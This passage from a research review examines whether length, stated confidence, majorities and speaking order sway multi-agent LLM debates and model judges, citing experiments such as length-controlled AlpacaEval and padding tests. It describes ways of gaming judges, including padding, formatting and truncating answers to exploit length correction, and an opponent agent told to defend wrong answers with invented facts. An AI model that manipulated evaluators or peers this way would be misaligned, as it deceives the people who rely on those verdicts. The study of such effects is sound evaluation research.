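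In a second study, feedback was unavailable or costly, and participants were swayed by confident advisers whether or not those advisers were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying information about an adviser's record when the adviser was more confident, so overconfidence also discourages the checking that would expose it.

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who wants to seem well informed to an audience that eventually learns what happened. Even with this feedback, the expert typically prefers not to report truthfully and can credibly convey only part of what they know.

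### The parallel case for length

The argument for length resembles the argument for confidence. In the Norway example, suppose each person writes one sentence for every clue that supports their answer. A three-sentence text is then right 93% of the time and a two-sentence text 70%, the same rates as with confidence, so counting the clues is a good strategy for a reader who can't judge them. Researchers who study model judges therefore try to separate how much of a preference for longer text comes from the text's quality and how much from the amount of information in it.

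Length is also unreliable in cases where confidence is unreliable. A writer who honestly believes that Sydney is Australia's capital may produce a longer text than one who argues for Canberra, because Sydney's harbour, opera house and larger population provide plenty to write about. Calculations raise a different problem, because a long solution may show that its writer became confused, as in Du and colleagues' treasure-chest example.

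Padding is a more serious problem. Length is a useful sign only if writers stop when they run out of reasons. A person in a meeting has some incentive to stop, since talking takes effort and can annoy colleagues. A language model can easily add another paragraph, and training on human preferences may have taught it to do so. A reader who can tell a new reason from a restated one can still count reasons instead of words, but that requires some of the understanding that length was supposed to replace.

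### Which conditions an exchange between models meets

This view assumes that speakers share the listener's interests. Peer discussion comes close to meeting this condition, since the program asks every agent for the right answer and no agent gains by misleading the others. In a debate, each agent wins by persuading the judge, so an agent assigned to defend the answer "Sydney" has an incentive to sound certain. The judge then has to rely on the opponent's replies, rather than on shared interests, for protection against being misled.

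Calibration is harder to count on. Zhang and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence poorly matched their internal confidence, so a peer that reads "9 out of 10" learns little about what the other agent's own probabilities imply. Developers can try to train agents to report calibrated confidence. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer, using a logarithmic reward under which an agent that is right 70% of the time earns the most by reporting about 7. They also trained agents to use one another's scores. Combined with a method for starting from more varied answers, this training outperformed both ordinary peer discussion and a majority vote on six sets of reasoning questions.

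Copies of one model are equal in ability, as Bahrami and colleagues' formula requires, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Koriat studied a close parallel in humans by asking people the same questions twice, a week apart. On questions that most people got right, the answer a person was more confident in was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than their other answer, compared with 6.6 points when the two answers came from different people. Models from different families should make more independent errors, but using them may pair a weak model with a much stronger one, and sharing confidence made pairs worse when their abilities were that unequal.

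A one-off exchange provides no feedback. Well-matched partners who report their confidence accurately may not need any, since Bahrami and colleagues' pairs gained without it. Feedback matters when some speakers overstate their confidence. In a one-off exchange, a deciding agent can't discover which speakers do this, put their ratings on a common scale as Koriat did, or learn whose confidence to trust as Bang and colleagues' pairs did. Developers could record how often each agent is right at each level of confidence and show that record to the others, but they can compile it only from questions with known answers.

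## The view that majorities, order and prior beliefs decide the outcome

Length and confidence may have less influence than either their critics or their defenders assume. Research on groups of language models suggests that the outcome depends mostly on how many agents hold each answer, how capable the agents are, the order in which they speak and what each agent already believed. Few of these studies measured length or tone directly, so the case is partly indirect.

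### Why discussion may not change average accuracy

*Debate or Vote* compares one agent working alone, five agents that vote, and five agents that discuss the question before voting. Across seven sets of questions, the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 76.9% with a vote and 73.8% with the best form of discussion, so discussing first lost nearly two thirds of the gain from voting. Llama3.1-8B averaged 62.0% alone, 72.4% with a vote and 69.9% with the best form of discussion. Discussion beat the vote on some sets, including common-sense questions with Qwen2.5-7B, where the difference was 2.7 points.

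The paper explains this with a simple model of what agents do when they read one another's answers:

1. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer. Its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of its total weight.
2. In each round, the agent reads the latest answers, including its own.
3. It adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

The agent in this model only counts answers, so the length and tone of the supporting text have no effect. Let a be its weight on the right answer, A its total weight, n the number of answers it reads and c the number of those that are right. Then

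new chance of being right = (a + c) / (A + n)

The agent's present chance is p = a / A. If the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of c is n × p. The expected new chance is then (A × p + n × p) / (A + n), which equals p. Such a quantity is a martingale, meaning that it can rise or fall at each step but its expected next value always equals its present value.

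Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 2 on Canberra and 1 on Sydney, so each is right two thirds of the time. If all three answer Canberra in the first round, each agent's chance of being right rises to 5/6, and if all three answer Sydney, it falls to 1/3. Averaged over every possible first round, the chance stays at 2/3.

Before any discussion, the three agents make errors independently, and their majority vote is right 74.1% of the time. After one round, this falls to 72.4%, because the agents have all read the same answers and tend to make the same mistakes. Discussion can therefore reduce the benefit of voting even when each agent remains as accurate as before.

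The result is exact for identical agents that all read one another. It may not hold for a single agent among unequal peers, because a weak agent can improve on average by reading strong ones. Real discussions fit the result roughly. In one test on formal logic, researchers reran the next round of a discussion five times from the same starting point, and average accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of its previous value in all six comparisons. The nine-point fall on formal logic over five rounds, in a different set-up, is too large to fit the result well.

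Newer models may also do more than count how many agents gave each answer. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found little gain over a vote with Qwen2.5-3B but gains across rounds with the later Qwen3-4B. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of what it has read to the martingale theory, and shows that expected accuracy rises if the critique favors right answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale theory alongside a rival theory, by Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can beat a vote. The martingale is best treated as a baseline that describes agents that count answers without checking the arguments for them.

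### What happens when one agent counts for more

Length and confidence could affect the third step, if an agent adds more than 1 for an answer that comes with a long or confident argument. In the simplest case, an agent with no view of its own reads two right answers and one wrong one, and adopts each with a probability proportional to its weight. With equal weights, the agent is right with probability 2/3. If the wrong answer has double weight, the probability falls to 2 / (2 + 2), or 1/2.

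If one of the right agents counts double instead, the probability rises to 3/4. If each of the three agents is equally likely to count double, the average is (1/2 + 3/4 + 3/4) / 3, which is 2/3 again. Steady accuracy across rounds is therefore weak evidence that style has no influence, because the errors style causes and the errors it prevents can cancel out.

Zhu and colleagues proved that expected accuracy rises from round to round if agents give more weight to surer answers and surer answers are more often right. *Debate or Vote* shows how much accuracy can depend on which agents have influence. In one variant, any agent that had once given the right answer kept it for the rest of the discussion. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in ordinary discussion. Nobody could use this variant in practice, because it requires knowing the answers.

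Prior beliefs limit all of these effects. An agent that starts with weights of 2 on Canberra and 1 on Sydney has a 67% chance of being right. If it then reads two right answers and a wrong one that counts double, that chance falls to 57%. For an agent that starts with weights of 20 and 10, the same answers lower it only to 65%. When an agent already has a firm view, one long message or a small majority has little effect.

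### Majority pressure

The number of peers on each side can matter enormously. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had agents running on GPT-4o answer exam questions after seeing answers from four peers. The researchers used the answer key to decide how many of the four were right:

| Right answers among the four peers | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| One | 14.0% |
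| Two | 61.2% |
| Three | 89.2% |

Replacing one wrong peer with a right one raised accuracy by 47 points when it turned a lone right answer into an even split. Length or tone would have to change accuracy by tens of points to have a comparable effect.

Wynn and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ordinary discussions, where nobody controlled the peers' answers. Agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent with the right answer was most likely to abandon it when no other agent shared it. On a broad multiple-choice exam, a group of one Llama-3.1-8B agent and two weaker Mistral-7B agents scored 40.0% when they voted on their first answers and 28.0% after discussion. But a group with one agent from each of three models improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same exam. Promising agents a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce changes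 from right to wrong.

These figures probably overstate the pressure. When only one agent gives the right answer, the question is likely to be hard, and that agent may have been unsure of its answer before it read the other agents' answers.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) compares rival causes more directly. Agents solved logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. The researchers changed one feature of the discussion at a time, such as the number of agents or the mix of models. The agents' own reasoning ability and the variety of models mattered most, and majority pressure discouraged agents from correcting errors independently. Letting agents see one another's confidence scores brought only limited gains. This counts against a large effect of stated confidence, though a confidence score may sway an agent less than a long,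 assertive argument.

### Stronger models and prior beliefs

A majority can still lose to a single capable opponent. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, ran more than 2,500 debates on five political topics, including basic income and the death penalty. After each of three turns, a neutral GPT-4o agent picked the most persuasive debater. The researchers varied the number of agents on each side and whether those agents ran on a larger or smaller model from the same company.

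| In favor | Against | Turns won by the side in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Two larger | One larger | 63.5% |
| One larger | Two larger | 39.4% |
| One larger | One smaller | 74.3% |
| One smaller | One larger | 39.8% |
| One larger | Two smaller | 66.3% |
| Two smaller | One larger | 42.2% |

As with length, each shift is half the difference between paired rows. Having two agents against one shifted the outcome by about 12 points, and having the larger model shifted it by about 17. A single larger model facing two smaller ones won 62% of turns on average.

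These topics have no right answers, so the study measures influence but cannot show whether that influence leads to error. Style may also explain part of both effects. A larger model may sound more fluent or assertive, although it could not win by writing at great length, because the study limited each response to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Two debaters can write more than one, so part of the majority's advantage may come from length. Ko and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of number by varying both how much the opponents wrote and how many there were.

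Choi and colleagues also found signs of prior beliefs in the neutral agent, which leaned one way on some topics when given balanced arguments before the debates. In the debates, its verdicts on the death penalty leaned toward the opposing side. The side with more agents still did better on every topic, so the prior shifted the neutral agent's starting point but did not remove the advantage of having more agents.

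### Speaking order

The order of contributions can give some agents more weight than others, as in the example of the agent that counts double. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents answer alone and then read one another's answers. In a condition called "Truth Last", the program placed the right answers at the end of what each agent read. On logical deduction, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 41.2% to 64.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 87.2% to 90.4%. Qwen-plus, a stronger model, stayed at 94.0%.

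Later answers had more influence whether they were right or wrong. For three selected questions, the researchers built up discussions from 40 right answers and 40 wrong ones. After 40 answers for one side, about 20 later answers for the other were enough to change the outcome half the time, so by this estimate a later answer counted about twice as much as an earlier one. The estimate comes from two small models and very few questions. However, style cannot explain the difference, because each answer had the same wording wherever it appeared.

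Speaking first helps when agents take turns. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one stronger agent in a group with two copies of a weaker one and had them speak in turn for four rounds. Across ten pairings of models and four sets of exam questions, putting the stronger agent last greatly reduced its influence and made the group less accurate. This is compatible with the result from Zhang and colleagues, who rearranged answers that agents had already written, which favors whatever an agent has read most recently. When agents speak in turn, the first speaker affects what the others write, so first answers regain the advantage they had in the human maths groups.

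Order effects may also fade during a debate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent debated in all six possible orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, attitudes early in the debate moved toward the party whose agent spoke first, but the differences between orders had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

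Xu and colleagues also tested something close to style by prompting agents to be more or less extraverted. This mainly changed how much the agents wrote and had no consistent effect on whose answer prevailed. Making an agent less agreeable did consistently give it more influence. These results are some of the best evidence here that length has little influence among agents. Their main limits are that the prompts changed the agents' manner as well as how much they wrote, and that the stronger agent always spoke last in these trials.

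### Agents that change their answers alone

When an agent flips after reading a long or confident message, the message seems to have persuaded it. But the agent may have flipped only because the program asked the question again. Hao and colleagues tested this with five copies of GPT-4o, which gave conflicting first answers to about a fifth of 4,900 exam questions. For 1,040 of the disputed questions, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer every time:

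| What the agent saw | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from its peers | 37.0% |
| Peers' answers | 46.9% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

The 37% is the share of all answers that changed without any peer influence. Reflection explains a larger share of the changes made after agents saw their peers' answers. Of these 2,436 changed answers, 55% also changed when the agent reconsidered alone, though not always to the same new answer. Peers still had an effect. Among the answers that agents kept when reconsidering alone, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the agent could see it.

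Length and tone can influence an agent only through the reasoning it reads, and adding the reasoning raised the net share of changed answers by less than 4 points. More individual answers changed than this net figure shows. In 487 of the 5,200 cases, an agent adopted a peer's answer only when it could read the reasoning, though some of those changes were probably chance, since GPT-4o does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. The reasoning also did not improve the group's decisions. Across all 4,900 questions, a vote was right 77.35% of the time both after agents reconsidered alone and after a full exchange, which used 57% more tokens.

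Copies of one model tend to write at similar length, so an unusually long message might have more influence. Hao and colleagues also showed agents a single peer with a wrong answer, in 500 cases chosen because agents seemed likely to give way. In one version the peer only asserted that the answer was correct, and in another it added about 130 tokens of generic text that did nothing to solve the problem. The generic text made GPT-4o adopt the wrong answer 13.4 points more often and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 12.0 points less often, and it made little difference to Qwen3-Plus. Plausible but wrong reasoning about the question persuaded all three models more often than generic text did, by 8.8 to 25.4 points. This reasoning was also about 100 tokens longer, but the mixed results for generic text suggest that extra words alone do not reliably persuade.

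A changed answer is therefore evidence of persuasion only if the experiment includes a control in which the agent reconsiders alone. The control has to use the same model and wording, because both affect how often answers change. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. On another exam, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when the prompt told it to reconsider.

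Suppose that 37% of agents change their answers when they reconsider alone, 47% do after a short message, and 50% do after a long message for the same answer. The long message then accounts for 13 percentage points, of which its extra length accounts for 3. An experiment that compares only long and short messages can measure the effect of length, because reconsideration adds to both figures. Wynn and colleagues did not test agents reconsidering alone, so their agents might have abandoned some of those right answers without reading anyone else's messages.

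## Do model judges prefer longer answers that are no better?

The effect of length is easier to test on model judges than on agents in a peer discussion. A judge starts with no answer, so it cannot change its mind merely because it is asked again. Researchers can show it two answers of equal quality but different length and count how often it picks the longer one. Most of the evidence comes from the automatic grading of chatbots, where model judges replace human graders because people are slow and expensive.

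### Early tests

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a list of five items became ten. A judge failed the test if it preferred the longer version.

| Judge | Failure rate |
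|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 8.7% |

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two. The judges always called a tie when the two answers were identical, so they were not picking winners at random. The failures are also hard to defend as judgments of quality, because a reader of the doubled list has to go through every point twice. But the test covers only crude padding in a single format, and a judge that passes it may still favor padding that is harder to spot.

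Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 did lean toward length in more ordinary comparisons. They had one small model write 100 answers to each of three writing tasks, such as a travel blog about Hawaii, and had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers. When the lengths differed enough, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one. The longer blogs may have been better, however, so the researchers turned to a collection of chatbot conversations that people had already compared. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had preferred the longer conversation and agreed much less often with people who had preferred the shorter one. They turned this gap into a measure:

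length bias = disagreement when people chose the shorter − disagreement when people chose the longer

The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. If we treat the human choice as correct, half of each figure is the shift toward the longer answer, or about 16 percentage points for GPT-4 and 21 for GPT-3.5.

Those shifts may be too large, because the measure can be positive even for a judge with no length bias. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and a person and a judge each identify the better answer 80% of the time, independently and regardless of length. When the person picks the longer answer, they are right 90% of the time, and the judge disagrees in 26% of cases. When the person picks the shorter answer, they are right only 63% of the time, and the judge disagrees in 42% of cases. The measure is then 0.16, although neither favors longer answers. People in this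 collection tended to prefer longer conversations, so some of GPT-4's 0.328 may come from this effect. But the measure doesn't capture any unjustified preference for length that GPT-4 shared with people.

GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, also favored length when it judged debates. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a tournament in which debaters were told to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and their ratings rose with the word count. The researchers had been unable to tell whether a change to their debates had improved the arguments or only lengthened them. The tournament does not fully settle this, since a 300-word argument has room for evidence that a 100-word argument must leave out.

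### Taking length out of a win rate

By 2024 the preference for length had become a practical problem for AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chatbots. AlpacaEval gives a chatbot 805 requests, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot's win rate is the average probability, according to the judge, that its answer is better. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition.

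Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a developer could easily change this score by telling a model how detailed to be. When they told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose to 64.3%, and when they told it to be concise while still providing all the necessary information, the rate fell to 22.9%. The instruction to give more detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%.

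Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length. It starts from a regression, a formula fitted to the judge's past verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term stands for how good the chatbot is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term allows for requests that suit one of them better. The length term is

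φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of that difference)

where φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on that chatbot follow length. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the fifth. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Fit the three terms to the judge's verdicts on the chatbot.
2. Set the length term to zero, as if the two answers were equally long.
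3. Recalculate the probability of winning for each request and take the average.

In a made-up example, a chatbot is exactly as good as the baseline and φ equals 1. If its answer to a request is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.76 and the chatbot has a 68% probability of winning. At two standard deviations, the probability is 72%. Without the length term, both probabilities are 50%.

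With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when detailed. One older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places in the ranking. Dubois and colleagues also compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). The website's visitors may also prefer long answers, so agreement with them cannot show that the correction removed all the unearned advantage of length.

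The correction can also remove an advantage that a chatbot has earned. If a chatbot writes more on requests where it has more to say, its longer answers are also its better ones, and the regression may attribute their wins to length.

A developer could exploit the length correction by cutting most of a chatbot's answers to a few characters and leaving only the strongest ones whole. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 answers. After the cuts, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. A safeguard that limits the length term reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. Length can still affect the corrected rate when no one is trying to exploit it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a single model's corrected win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length the researchers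 requested.

### Words and information

Judges might prefer long answers for the information they contain rather than for their length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality a judge perceives in an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and usually grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable a text remains to someone who has read the question. They assume that perceived quality rises with the sum of desirability and information mass.

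To test the split, the researchers changed one part while trying to hold the other constant, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the altered answers with ordinary ones. An answer pasted three times, which tripled its length without adding information, won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost clearly. So did illogical, biased and self-contradictory answers, although their information mass was similar to that of ordinary answers. When the researchers asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones.

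The judge gave no credit for bare repetition in the pasted answers, which supports the view that length is a useful sign. Defenders of that view can add that a detailed answer often deserves to beat a concise one. But conditional entropy does not distinguish useful information from useless, or true statements from false. A page on Sydney's harbour, population and opera house has a high information mass but gives no reason to think that Sydney is Australia's capital. GPT-4 Turbo penalized detail that was clearly off-topic, so detail that looks relevant is the greater risk.

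The same results also partly support critics of length. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50.0% to 70.2%, and raised GPT-3.5's average over six sets of requests from 13.9% to 37.4%. The prompt gave GPT-3.5 no new knowledge, but it may have drawn out knowledge that the shorter answers left unused. If so, some of the gain was deserved, but we can't tell how much from win rates alone.

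Hu and colleagues also built a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. They tested models on both versions before and after training on human preferences. The training raised win rates on both, but by more on the original, where longer answers could benefit from their length. This fits the suggestion that preference training teaches models to write longer answers as well as better ones.

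A judge's own opinion of an answer counts as well as the amount of information in it, which is relevant to those who stress prior beliefs. The evidence is that flawed answers lost to ordinary ones with a similar information mass. The tests used one judge and two answers, so they have no bearing on majorities. Debates often set a short right answer against a long wrong one, but the experiments varied only one factor at a time, so they cannot show how much extra information would make up for being wrong.

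Some evidence on that case comes from a 2024 study by Chiang and Lee, which Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* The study used maths questions that contained their own answers, so no calculation was needed. GPT-4 judges systematically preferred long answers to short ones, even when the long answer was wrong and the short one right. GPT-4 was a strong model for its time and should have found these questions trivial, so ability alone did not prevent this bias.

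### Five judges from 2025

More recent judges differ. Soumik tested five of them between April and June 2025, using the two kinds of pair described earlier. In the padded pairs, which should end in ties, texts averaging 64 words were paired with expanded versions averaging 178. In the cut-off pairs, complete answers averaging 485 words were paired with roughly their first 182 words.

The score for the padded pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one. It runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the shorter text, to +1, for a judge that always picks the longer. Ties count for neither side.

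| Judge | Padded pairs: lean toward longer | Cut-off pairs: complete answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

If a tie counts as half a win, padding shifts verdicts toward the longer answer by half of each score, which is 22 points with Llama as judge, 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five judges recognized completeness, and two of them did so without a clear preference for padding, so a model evidently does not need to prefer padded text to appreciate a full answer.

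The smaller scores are uncertain. There were only 50 padded pairs, so Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter text six more times than the longer, and GPT-4o's −0.04 is a difference of two. For a judge that never calls a tie, chance alone gives a standard error of about 0.14, so Claude and GPT-4o may both be neutral, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's lean is less certain than the two larger ones. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the model asked to expand the text shortened it instead, so the original was the longer text. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the scores measure a preference for longer text more exactly than a preference for padding.

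Neither kind of pair includes a long answer that is worse than a short one. When two answers are equally good, a judge has little besides length to choose by, so length should have a smaller effect when one answer has an obvious flaw.

Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges, while Llama had a stronger preference for length. Soumik showed them the same content as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold type. On the same scale, the preference for the formatted version ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the formatted text 57% of the time, while every judge but GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Since long chatbot answers may also contain more headings and lists, some apparent length bias in ordinary comparisons may be a preference for formatting. The order of the answers had little effect,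 with scores of 0.04 or less, but Soumik measured it on identical texts, which even the judges of 2023 recognized as ties.

These tests predate all models released in 2026. The change since 2023 is encouraging in one respect, since no judge in the table comes close to the failure rates of Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 on repeated lists. But Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were all in use at the same time and treated length very differently, so a newer model's release date is a poor guide to its length bias, and developers have to measure it.

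### Judges that reason first

Reasoning through the answers before giving a verdict should make a judge less likely to favor extra text that adds nothing. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model that can run with or without a reasoning stage. They took pairs in which one answer was known to be worse and had another model make that answer wordier. The judge scored 73.9 for consistency without reasoning and 83.5 with it.

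Reasoning also raised the same model's average accuracy by about 10.5 points on ordinary pairs with no added padding, so the gain of nearly 10 points on padded pairs does not show that reasoning reduces length bias in particular. The model seems to have become a better judge in general, with padding lowering its accuracy about as much as before. The experiment also padded only the worse answers, so it cannot separate a preference for length from confusion caused by length.

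Soumik's results are less favorable. He gave the same five judges two more elaborate prompts. One asked for step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The other also asked for scores on five criteria, and with that prompt he ran each comparison in both orders.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Step-by-step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
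| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The average lean toward the longer text rose from +0.18 with the basic prompt to +0.30 with step-by-step analysis and +0.33 with the combined prompt. GPT-4o and Claude no longer appeared neutral, possibly because a judge asked to list the merits of each answer finds more to list in the longer one. The combined prompt's criteria also included completeness, which a padded answer may seem to satisfy.

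Yet the combined prompt improved some judges on real comparisons. Claude's agreement with human preferences rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. A prompt can thus make a judge agree more with people while also making it more likely to favor padded answers. Either longer answers in ordinary use are often better, or people and judges share a bias toward length. Either way, a developer who chose a prompt by its agreement with people would not notice that it had made the judge favor padding more.

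### Long arguments and spoken answers

Length can also make verdicts less accurate without favoring either side. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 rank the arguments within written debates by strength. They compared these rankings with those from a formal method that raises an argument's score when other arguments support it and lowers it when others attack it. With plain instructions, the rank correlation was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments, 0.11 for the third quarter and 0.24 for the longest. When the models first saw three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.69 for every quarter.

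Sanayei and colleagues call this pattern a length bias, but they measured how accurately models ranked long arguments, not whether models ranked them too high. An advocate of Sydney could gain from writing at length even if models don't favor long arguments, because noisier verdicts help whichever side is wrong.

Judges that listen to speech show the more familiar preference for longer answers. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) converted written chatbot conversations to speech and selected pairs that people had rated as ties in writing. When the transcripts differed by at least five tokens, all the models they tested favored the longer answer (p < 0.01). As with Saito and colleagues' comparisons, nobody had padded these answers, so the longer ones may have had small merits that the human raters overlooked.

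This preference did little damage to the overall rankings of chatbots. The ranking by GPT-4o's audio version still had a correlation above 0.9 with the human one. Manakul and colleagues explain that only about 20% of the comparisons were ties, and that no chatbot consistently gained from the preference. In other settings, some chatbots may consistently gain. Borisov and colleagues asked 76 models questions that need only a very short answer, such as the capital of Australia, and found that the typical amount of unnecessary text varied about tenfold between models. A judge that favors length will consistently favor the wordiest of those models, so its errors will not cancel out.

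### Whether a jury cures the bias

Adding judges helps when their errors are independent, but a shared preference for length is not an independent error. Majority voting strengthens any tendency the judges share, whether toward correct answers or longer ones. Suppose each judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the judges vote independently, a majority vote among three picks the longer answer 64.8% of the time, and a majority vote among nine picks it 73.3%.

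Real juries should amplify the length bias less than this, because their members tend to agree for other reasons too. Nine judges who always voted alike would pick the longer answer 60% of the time, just as one judge does. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes, so they were much closer to nine identical judges than to nine independent ones. A jury of similar models would then have about the same length bias as one of its members, and would be little more accurate despite its extra cost.

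Judges with different leans can partly offset one another. Soumik's scores allow a rough calculation of what three-member juries would do with the padded pairs, if the judges voted independently and settled each tie by tossing a coin:

| Jury | Prompt | Longer text wins |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Basic | 76% |
| Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | Basic | 57% |
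| Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | Combined | 74% |

With the basic prompt, the jury of Llama, GPT-4o and Claude is much less biased toward length than Llama alone, which would pick the longer text 72% of the time, but more biased than GPT-4o alone, which would pick it 48% of the time. On length, a developer who has measured each judge's bias would therefore do better to use the neutral one. A mixed jury is more useful to a developer who has not measured them, because it protects against relying on a strongly biased judge. That protection is fragile, since the same jury is nearly as biased as the first one when the combined prompt pushes all three judges toward length.

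Mixed panels have done well by other measures. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of smaller models from different families with a single large judge on six data sets. The panel performed better, cost less than a seventh as much, and showed less favoritism toward answers from the judges' own model families. A mixed panel is well suited to reducing this favoritism because each family favors different answers, so their biases tend to offset each other. But several families often share a preference for length, as Llama and the two Gemini models did, so a panel that reduces favoritism won't necessarily reduce length bias.

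Soumik cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which adding more perspectives to a group of model judges amplified some biases. He also cites a 2026 work by Zhao and colleagues, who try to estimate the judges' shared biases and allow for them when combining the verdicts. A simple majority vote can't do this, because it counts a shared preference as agreement about quality.

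## Do longer arguments change what other agents decide?

A deciding agent might resist long arguments better than a judge, because it can work out the answer itself and reads several opinions at once. Ko and colleagues tested whether one peer can still mislead such an agent by writing more, as the babble hypothesis about people would suggest.

### One long argument among five opinions

In each trial, five peers answered a multiple-choice question and gave a reason. Four tried to answer correctly, in one sentence. The fifth, the opponent, had to defend a particular wrong option as persuasively as it could, with invented facts if necessary. The researchers varied the requested length of its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. The deciding agent then read all five opinions and chose an answer without explaining it. All six agents ran on the same model, either Qwen2.5 7B or Qwen2.5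 14B.

The clearest results came from questions designed to reveal social bias. Each question follows a short passage about two people and offers three options, one of which is that the answer can't be determined. In the clear-context version, the passage contains the answer. In the ambiguous version it doesn't, so "can't be determined" is right. The 14B agent did steadily worse on clear-context questions as the opponent wrote more:

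| Opponent's argument | Average words | Accuracy, gender | Accuracy, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 53–58 | 81.35% | 91.42% |
| Three sentences | 76–79 | 79.83% | 89.10% |
| Five sentences | 117–118 | 77.47% | 86.48% |
| One paragraph | 111–112 | 77.22% | 86.02% |
| Three paragraphs | 253–254 | 71.90% | 81.22% |

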